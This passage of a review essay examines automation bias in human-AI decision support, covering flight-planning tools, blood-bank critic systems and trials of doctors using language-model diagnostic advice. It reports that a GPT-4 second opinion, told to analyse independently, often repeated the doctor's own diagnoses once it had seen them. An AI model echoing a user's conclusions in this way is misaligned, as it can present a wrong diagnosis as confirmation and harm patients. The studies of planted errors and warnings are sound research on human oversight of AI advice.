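Layton and colleagues had not expected this. They had predicted that automatic proposals would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but hadn't noticed that the prediction applied to Case 1. They admit making the same oversight as the pilots who received the proposals. A later paper, *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997), traces brittleness to designers' inability to anticipate every situation in which people will use a system. Case 1 is a small example, because the designers missed the problem in a case they had written themselves.

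The sketchers did worse in case 2. Four of the ten chose a southern route into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 percent more fuel. Three sketchers never opened the wind map. The computer's knowledge was adequate for this case, as it was for the covered cases in the AIDA evaluation, where technologists did the analysis themselves and made no errors. But AIDA checked the technologists' work, whereas nothing in the sketching tool drew attention to the wind.

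### When the computer proposed a poor route

The researchers chose Case 3 because the computer did badly on it. The flight was from Cheyenne to San Antonio, with thunderstorms scattered over a wide area. The computer treated the forecast as certain. With the strictest limits on turbulence and precipitation, it found an eastern route between two severe storms, which could have grown and merged, as Texas storms often do in summer. A western route was better, and the computer would find it if a pilot accepted light turbulence and light precipitation.

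The pattern of choices (one, three and four out of ten) agrees with the pilot study in the blood bank, but the evidence is weak. The chi-square test that the researchers applied to the other cases gives a p-value of about 0.30 here. The first and last groups differ by 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8 points in the opposite direction to 60 points. Reliably detecting a real difference of that size would take a little over 30 pilots per group.

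Layton and colleagues write that a system design induced 40 percent of pilots to select a poor plan. That overstates the effect, because one in ten of the pilots who sketched routes chose the same plan without seeing any proposal. The best estimate is therefore that the automatic proposal caused 30 percent of pilots to choose the poor plan. Still, the experiment comes closer to measuring induced errors than the blood-bank pilot study did.

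The pilots who accepted the proposal had generally considered other routes. Nine of the ten in the automatic group worked out routes on more than one side of the storms, compared with five sketchers and three of those who could request a route (p = 0.022). Several of them drew the western route but rejected it only because moderate turbulence was forecast for the last third of the flight. They then went back to the computer's route without examining its weakness as closely. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

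The sketcher who chose the eastern route decided one leg at a time, always moving away from the nearest storm, and never compared the two directions as a whole. He later said that the western route was clearly better. Another sketcher went all the way around the storms to the east and used 24 percent more fuel than the western route needed.

For these reasons, Layton and colleagues reject the advice to limit automation so that people stay involved, calling it "too simplistic". They also consider overreliance too shallow an explanation, because a designer can't learn from it which feature of the tool caused the trouble. They found no apparent relationship between pilots' flying experience and their performance.

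Layton and colleagues suggest two changes. The computer could display the best route on each side of a storm so that pilots would have to compare them, although pilots might then overlook a better route that was not shown. It could also act as a critic, warning pilots about routes that pass too close to a developing storm. They point out that designers would first have to predict which errors people make, as the Ohio State group had done for antibody identification.

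### Whether the doctor or the AI goes first

The recent medical trials use large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which can diagnose a patient from a written description. These models need no hand-written rules, but they still make mistakes, often in fluent and confident prose.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters if the doctor or the AI gives the first opinion. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, each had an hour to work on up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Two doctors graded the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing which group each came from.

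In the AI-first group, doctors pasted in the case and could read the AI's analysis before answering. In the clinician-first group, doctors answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites. They then pasted in the case with their answers, read the AI's analysis, and revised or kept their answers. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently, then compare its conclusions with the doctor's and critique each diagnosis. The AI-first group could ask for this comparison too.

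Both versions of the aid made recommendations, and the second opinion also included a critique, whereas AIDA only critiqued. Everett and colleagues trace their design to two systems from 1983 that critiqued doctors' plans.

| | Mean score | Gain over doctors without AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 75% | |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
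| AI first, then doctor | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) |
| AI alone | 87% | |

The AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher than the clinician-first group, a difference that could be due to chance (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6, p = 0.22). The researchers designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it can't show that the two orders are equivalent. But the interval suggests that any benefit from having the doctor go first is small, at most about two points on these cases.

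The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would affect a patient's treatment (95% interval 1.1 to 16, p = 0.026). This was one of several secondary results, and the test treated every case as a separate observation even though each doctor solved about four. The true p-value is probably higher. The AI-first group also took less time per case (631 seconds against 688), but this difference was not significant.

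These results seem to contradict the idea that people should do the work before they see the computer's conclusions. However, the AI was very good at these cases, outscoring the unaided doctors by 12 points. The cases therefore resemble the covered cases in the blood-bank experiments, where one would expect a computer that supplies conclusions to do well. Everett and colleagues planted no errors and don't report separately on the cases the AI got wrong, so the trial provides little evidence about brittleness.

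For the clinician-first group, there is also a record of each person's answers before and after the computer's advice, which the published results of the AIDA evaluation lack. On the final diagnosis and next steps, scores rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. Some of the 12 may be errors induced by the AI, but 11 were drops of a single point out of four, which could also come from the graders' judgement.

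A second opinion from a language model has another weakness. Although the AI was instructed to give an independent view, it often didn't once it had seen the doctor's answer. In a comparison of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 percent of cases when it had seen them. When it hadn't seen a doctor's answers, its list included all three diagnoses that doctors in the other group had given for the same case only 3 percent of the time. The AI could list five diagnoses, so it had room to add two to the doctor's three. But a doctor with a wrong diagnosis might see it repeated and take that as confirmation.

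The doctors who went first got a less independent adviser, so the trial does not cleanly compare the two orders. AIDA could not have this problem, because its rules stayed the same whatever the technologist marked.

The customised design may matter more than the order. In an earlier trial that used the same written cases, access to an unmodified GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' performance, although the AI scored well on its own. Everett and colleagues attribute the later improvement to the way their version structured the work. Familiarity with generative AI may also have contributed, since about a third of the doctors in the earlier trial had never used it, compared with 8 percent in the later one.

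Other researchers did find that order affects how much people defer. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that both doctors and laypeople deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first, and that explanations shown first had a particularly strong effect on doctors. The two findings are compatible, since deferring to an AI that is usually right improves the average score.

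### Errors planted in the AI's advice

Researchers have altered an AI's advice to see how much harm deferring to it does when it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on technological suggestions. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on using AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

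Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. ChatGPT only made recommendations, and doctors could read them before committing to an answer. About 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

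The doctors who received error-free advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and those who received the flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The accuracy of the doctors' first-ranked diagnosis was 90.5 percent with error-free advice and 76.1 percent with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

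These averages cover all six cases, but the flawed group received correct advice on three of them. If it did as well as the other group on those three, the whole loss came from the three cases with errors. The loss on those cases would then be twice the average, or about 28 points on the overall score and 37 on the first-ranked diagnosis.

Like the blood-bank pilot study, the trial had no unaided group. The researchers attribute the decline to automation bias, but part of it may have come from losing the help of correct advice.

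Planting errors gives researchers control, but the mistakes are artificial. A planted error may be easier to spot than a natural one if it clashes with the rest of the AI's reasoning, or harder if the researchers wrote it to be convincing. An adviser that is wrong half the time should also make people suspicious fairly quickly, so rarer errors might each do more damage.

An experiment with mammograms used a lower error rate and let trust build up first. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

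*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For moderately experienced readers the figures were 81.3 and 24.8 percent, and for very experienced readers 82.3 and 45.5 percent. Experience helped, unlike in the flight-planning study, but even the very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

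The table sets these results beside the uncovered case in the AIDA evaluation.

| Study | What the aid did | Cases the computer got wrong | Compared with | Result on those cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA evaluation | Critiqued | 1 of 4 | No aid | Error rate 31 points lower |
| Layton and colleagues, automatic proposals | Recommended | 1 of 4 | Sketching only | Poor choices 30 points more common |
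| Planted errors, ChatGPT-4o | Recommended | 3 of 6 | Correct advice | Score about 28 points lower (estimate) |
| Planted errors, mammograms | Recommended | 12 of 50 | Correct advice | Accuracy 37 to 60 points lower |

The first two differences could be due to chance. The comparison groups also matter, because a wrong recommendation will look worse against a right one than against none. If the last two studies had included a group without advice for comparison, the losses would very probably have been smaller.

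All three studies of recommendations point in the same direction as the blood-bank pilot study, in which technologists made more errors when the computer supplied conclusions. None of them tests the other Ohio State finding, that people with a faulty critic can do better than people with no help. AIDA's knowledge was also only incomplete for the case it didn't cover, whereas a planted error makes the whole recommendation wrong.

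### A warning attached to the advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tried to reduce the harm from wrong AI recommendations without changing how doctor and AI divide the work. Seventy-two doctors with AI training evaluated six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases again contained deliberate, clinically significant errors, and this time both groups received them.

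One group of doctors saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark, to give them a rough idea of how much to trust it. For each case, this group also saw an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light. Three language models from different developers supplied the ratings, and the display used the average.

Qazi and colleagues report that doctors who had the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). That is about half of the 14 points that doctors lost with flawed advice in the 2025 trial, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and the doctors may have differed too. The interval is wide, and the true benefit could be too small to matter much. Doctors received both cues together, so the trial can't separate the effect of the case-by-case light from that of the general reminder that ChatGPT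 makes mistakes.

This arrangement reverses AIDA's, because the aid makes a recommendation and the check applies to the computer's work instead of the person's. It doesn't help a doctor who has made a mistake without consulting ChatGPT. It also wouldn't have helped the four pilots who flew south into a headwind, though a critic that checked their own routes might have.

The check works only if the other models don't share the first one's error. That is likely with planted errors, because the researchers put them in the first model alone. Natural errors may be shared. In the ficin example, a second program that also lacked the rule about enzymes would have approved the first program's decision to rule out anti-Fy(a), and the technologist would have seen a green light beside the mistake.

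## What the studies show about keeping people engaged

In all of these experiments, a person made the final decision. Technologists gave the answer, airline pilots chose the route and doctors settled on a diagnosis, yet many of them accepted a wrong conclusion from a computer. In their 1997 paper on flight planning, Smith and colleagues describe keeping a person "in the loop" as the usual "safety valve" for brittleness, with designers expecting that person to apply their expertise in making the final decision.

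The four airline pilots who accepted the computer's poor route between two storms were in the loop by that definition. Guerlain and colleagues used a stricter one in the blood-bank pilot study, where staying in the loop meant that technologists applied their own expertise and judgment during the analysis. A technologist who has the computer do every rule-out and then signs the result meets the first definition but not the second.

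Legal scholars have found the same ambiguity. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe the roles a human in the loop might have so that regulators can choose among them. They want regulators to consider the person and machine as a whole system, and they propose alternatives to the "MABA-MABA" ("men are better at, machines are better at") approach, which divides a job by listing what each does best. Under that approach, a laboratory would give rule-outs to the computer because it applies a protocol without tiring. But technologists get to know a patient's reactions by doing the rule-outs, so automating them may weaken the judgment the technologists are supposed to contribute.

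### Measuring engagement

The Ohio State group's main results are counts of wrong final answers. These matter most to patients, but they measure engagement poorly on covered cases, because a technologist can get a perfect score by accepting the computer's conclusions without looking at the sheet. Final answers can help measure engagement only when the computer is wrong, and the AIDA evaluation had one such case. Even then, a technologist who answered wrong may have thought hard about the ficin panel but not known that ficin destroys Fy(a).

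Computer logs contain more detail. In the student experiment, the researchers used them to count skipped steps, such as not typing the patient's cells, as well as wrong answers. Logs are harder to use for comparing a critic with partial automation. If the computer rules out 15 antibodies on request, the log contains 15 marks but does not show whether the technologist looked at any of the cells. Marks that technologists make themselves are better evidence, though Galdes and Smith's tutor rightly did not treat a correct step as proof of understanding. Knowing what information people looked at is often more useful. Three of the airline pilots who sketched their own routes never opened the wind map, so they cannot have considered the winds it showed.

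A third method is to ask people to think aloud. Smith, McCoy and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, used the airline pilots' commentary to build models of how each version of the tool affected their reasoning in different situations. Without the commentary, the researchers would have known that some pilots chose the poor route, but not why they had rejected a better one they had drawn themselves. But people who have to explain themselves may take more care than they would alone, which would make a design look safer than it is. They also can't mention what never occurs to them. The researchers could tell that some pilots had overlooked the uncertainty of the forecast only because other pilots had talked about it.

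In a presentation on evaluating teams of people and AI, Roth recommends combining measures of the team's objective performance, users' trust and their mental models of how the system works with questionnaires. The test should include both textbook cases and edge cases at the limits of the AI's abilities. Measuring mental models would have been useful in the antibody experiments, since technologists who know that a critic has no rule about weak antibodies also know when to overrule it. Questionnaires are not enough on their own, since some students liked TMT but still failed the tests.

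Trust is also a doubtful measure of success. According to *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025), a paper on AI aids for clinicians, many studies judge such aids by trust, reliance, acceptance or performance on the task the AI was trained for, and so miss other kinds of value. The paper recommends more realistic studies that suit the field. In a blood bank, a program that kept track of open possibilities over a long workup might be useful even if it never changed a final answer.

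### Why critiquing might reduce errors

Engagement could explain the advantage of critiquing in three ways. Technologists who use a critic examine the raw reactions themselves, they commit to a view before the computer displays anything, and the computer's conclusion doesn't influence how they see the evidence. More simply, the critic may just catch slips, or technologists may learn from the training that comes with it.

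The AIDA evaluation does not support any of the three explanations based on engagement. The technologists without decision support also examined the raw reactions and reached their own conclusions without seeing a computer's. They were at least as engaged as the AIDA group but made far more errors. The difference Guerlain and colleagues found must therefore come from the critic's messages or whatever else the AIDA group received.

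Engagement can explain only a difference between a critic and a computer that does part of the work. Among the antibody experiments, only the pilot study compared the two, and catching slips could also explain its result. The table shows the possible explanations for each comparison.

| Comparison | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| Critic against no aid (AIDA evaluation) | Slips caught, training |
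| Critic against subtasks on request (pilot study) | All five |
| Sketching against computer-generated routes (flight planning) | Raw data, early commitment, no steering |
| Full tutoring against summaries only (students, checks off) | Training |

The flight-planning research provides the clearest evidence about engagement, because no version of the tool included a critic and all the airline pilots had similar training.

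The first case, with the line of thunderstorms, supports the explanation based on raw data. Pilots who sketched a route had to look closely at the forecast for each leg, and this made most of them allow for a forecast error. Smith and colleagues review an earlier study of planning that suggests why. Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth asked people to plan a day of errands on paper and found that they noticed opportunities to achieve one goal while pursuing another, rather than working strictly from the general to the particular. In the same way, a technologist who checks a cell to rule out anti-K may notice that its reaction is weaker than expected. One who is given a finished list of rule-outs has less reason to look.

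This explanation does not fully account for the wind map. People who do the work themselves see the data that the work requires, but a pilot can sketch a route without checking the wind.

The poor-route case suggests that the automatic proposal steered the pilots who received it, since they explored more alternatives than the others but examined the computer's route less closely than their own. Smith and colleagues also tested 27 dispatchers, the airline staff who plan and monitor flights from the ground. They concluded that an early recommendation affects how people assess the situation as well as how they evaluate alternatives. The evidence is stronger for the change in reasoning than for an effect on choices, because the difference Layton and colleagues observed in the number of poor routes could be due to chance.

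It is less clear whether early commitment helps. Everett and colleagues tested it most directly and found no benefit, but their AI was usually right, so there were few bad suggestions for commitment to protect against. People who have written down an answer are also probably slower to abandon it, which helps them resist bad suggestions but makes them more likely to reject good ones.

The student experiment is the best evidence that the program trains its users, since the treatment group still did much better with the program's checks switched off. Certified technologists have less to learn than students, so training probably explains less of AIDA's effect on them. The most likely explanation for most of that effect is that AIDA caught their slips. This is still useful to a hospital, but it makes AIDA's success weak evidence that critiquing works by keeping people engaged.

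### A model of the uncovered case

Engagement matters only if it helps people tell when to trust the computer. Mullin and Cohen (2013) used a simple probability analysis to study aids that give fallible advice, and found that an aid's value depends heavily on whether users can tell when the aid, or their own judgment, is likely to be wrong. Users who can't tell would do better to always accept the advice or always ignore it than to decide case by case.

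Suppose the computer is right on 90 percent of cases and the technologist on 50 percent, and the technologist accepts the computer's answer at random half the time. The technologist will then be right on 70 percent of cases (0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50). Accepting at random always gives an average of the two rates, so the result can never exceed the higher one. This may partly explain why teams of people and AI often perform worse than the AI alone, as In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reports. In Everett and colleagues' trial, too, the AI alone scored higher than either group of doctors who used it.

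The same kind of arithmetic can compare partial automation with a critic. All the inputs below are illustrative.

On an uncovered case, partial automation gives the technologist a wrong conclusion. If *d* is the chance that the technologist catches the mistake, the error rate is

1 − d.

With a critic, the technologist works out an answer first. Let *h* be the unaided error rate, *c* the chance that the critic's messages still lead the technologist to correct a wrong answer, and *s* the chance that a false warning overturns a right one. The error rate is

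h(1 − c) + (1 − h)s.

If *d* = 0.3, *h* = 0.5, *c* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.05, the error rate with automation is 70 percent. With the critic it is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 22.5 percent.

These inputs are invented, but most of them are plausible. In the mammogram experiment, radiologists judged 20 to 46 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong, depending on their experience, and 0.3 is within that range. An unaided error rate of 0.5 is typical of the hard cases in the AIDA evaluation. With these inputs, the critic lowers the error rate by 27.5 percentage points compared with no aid, close to the 31 points that Guerlain and colleagues found on their uncovered case.

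The value of *s* has the least support. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which student volunteers made errors about 65 percent of the time when a cockpit computer gave them deliberately false prompts, even though the flight instruments contradicted the prompts. Technologists should be harder to mislead, because a critic objects to something they have just worked out and are trained to judge, but 5 percent may still be too low.

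The model also provides a way to measure engagement. If automation left technologists' judgment intact, they would be right as often as when working alone, and *d* would equal 1 − *h*. Here *d* is 0.3 and 1 − *h* is 0.5, so on balance automation turns 20 of every 100 answers from right to wrong. These are induced errors in the strict sense. Researchers can calculate this difference only if they include an unaided group, which the pilot study appears to have lacked.

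#### How common uncovered cases have to be

Automation should do better than a critic on covered cases, because its conclusions are right and a critic still leaves room for human error. Suppose the error rates on covered cases are 2 percent with automation and 5 percent with a critic. If a share *u* of all cases is uncovered, the overall error rates are

automation: 0.02(1 − u) + 0.70u
critic: 0.05(1 − u) + 0.225u

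The two are equal when 0.03(1 − *u*) = 0.475*u*, which gives *u* = 0.03/0.505, or about 0.059. Critiquing therefore does better once uncovered cases exceed about 6 percent of the total.

Which design looks better depends heavily on the share of uncovered cases. If one case in 100 is uncovered, the error rate is 2.7 percent with automation and 5.2 percent with the critic. If one in four is uncovered, as in the AIDA evaluation, the rates are 19 and 9.4 percent. Researchers who study brittleness need many uncovered cases, but the average score on such a test set is a poor guide to which design would cause fewer errors in a working laboratory.

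The Ohio State experiments don't show what share of routine cases fall outside the program's knowledge. Strohm and colleagues found no wrong identifications in a year of routine work, which suggests that few cases are hard for technologists. But a case that is easy for a technologist can still be one the program doesn't cover. For example, a program without the enzyme rule can't interpret a ficin panel, though anyone who knows about enzymes can.

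The next table shows how the break-even share changes when one or two of the inputs change.

| Change to the inputs | Automation, uncovered | Critic, uncovered | Critiquing wins above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 22.5% | 5.9% |
| Technologists catch more of the computer's mistakes (d = 0.45) | 55% | 22.5% | 8.5% |
| Critic never helps on uncovered cases (c = 0) | 70% | 52.5% | 14.6% |
| False warnings overturn most right answers (s = 0.65) | 70% | 52.5% | 14.6% |
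| Both of the last two | 70% | 82.5% | Never |
| Critic as good as automation on covered cases (2%) | 70% | 22.5% | 0% |

In the third row, the critic's messages are useless on uncovered cases, but critiquing still does better because automation misleads more people than the critic does. The last row may be realistic for hard cases, since nobody in the AIDA group got a covered case wrong. In that situation, the only remaining argument for automation is that it saves time.

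The model treats *d* as fixed, but people probably check a computer less carefully if it is rarely wrong, which researchers call complacency. This would make *d* fall as uncovered cases became rarer, so experiments with many wrong suggestions may understate how often people miss a rare one. The effect on the break-even share is modest. Even if technologists never caught a mistake (*d* = 0), it would fall only from 5.9 to 3.7 percent. On these inputs, a laboratory whose program covers 99 percent of cases would still make fewer errors with automation, though about a third of the remaining errors would be computer mistakes that the technologist had unknowingly approved.

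### What critiquing costs

The most obvious drawback of critiquing is the extra time it takes. If one case in ten is uncovered, the model gives error rates of 8.8 percent with automation and 6.75 percent with a critic, so the critic prevents about two errors per 100 workups. If technologists need ten more minutes per workup to do the rule-outs themselves, the laboratory spends about eight hours for each error prevented. That is probably worthwhile for errors that would harm a patient, but later tests would catch some errors. If only 7 percent of cases are uncovered, the time rises to about 31 hours per error prevented. The delay is also a medical risk for a patient who is bleeding.

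Critiquing leaves more of the work with the technologist, whose unaided error rate probably rises on a busy night shift. This weakens the critic's advantage less than one might expect. If *h* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and nothing else changes, the critic's error rate on uncovered cases rises from 22.5 to 29.5 percent, still far below 70 percent. A fair comparison would also change *d*, since tired people are worse at catching a computer's mistakes.

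False warnings matter more on easy cases. A critic beats no aid on an uncovered case only if *hc* is greater than (1 − *h*)*s*, meaning that it corrects more errors than it causes. With *c* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.05, that requires an unaided error rate above 7.7 percent. If only 5 percent of technologists would get the case wrong alone, the critic raises the error rate to 6.75 percent, because there are few errors to correct and many right answers to overturn. The AIDA evaluation used hard cases, so it was unlikely to reveal this harm.

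Warnings can also annoy people. Irandoust cites the view that criticism from a computer may be easier to accept than criticism from a colleague because it stays private, but adds that users can still see a critic as interfering with their work. Technologists who find the messages irritating might delay marking their rule-outs until they are sure of the answer. The laboratory would then lose the early warnings, which are one of the main advantages of the design.

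The last problem is reliance on a critic when it raises no objection. Irandoust distinguishes critiques that challenge an opinion from positive ones that reinforce it. A critic that only flags errors never gives a positive critique, but a technologist used to its objections may well treat an empty screen as approval. That would be a mistake on a case the program doesn't cover, since it may have no rule that applies.

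This kind of reliance would raise *h*, because the technologist would do the first analysis less carefully and expect the program to find errors. Suppose *h* rises to 0.8. If the critic's other checks still work (*c* = 0.6), the error rate is 33 percent. If they don't (*c* = 0), it is 81 percent, higher than the 70 percent with automation. Having the person do the analysis gives little protection if the person does it carelessly and the critic has nothing useful to display.

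The student experiment suggests that people don't become dependent on a critic straight away, but the researchers tested the students immediately after a short course. Recent trials in which doctors received flawed recommendations from ChatGPT support a low value of *d*, but they did not involve a critic and can't show how carefully a technologist would work after a year with a critic that was nearly always right.

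A designer could reduce the risk by having the critic list the checks it has made and those it can't make. On a ficin panel, the program might display that it had checked for dose but had no rules about enzymes, so the technologist would know where to take more care. This works only for gaps that the designers know about.
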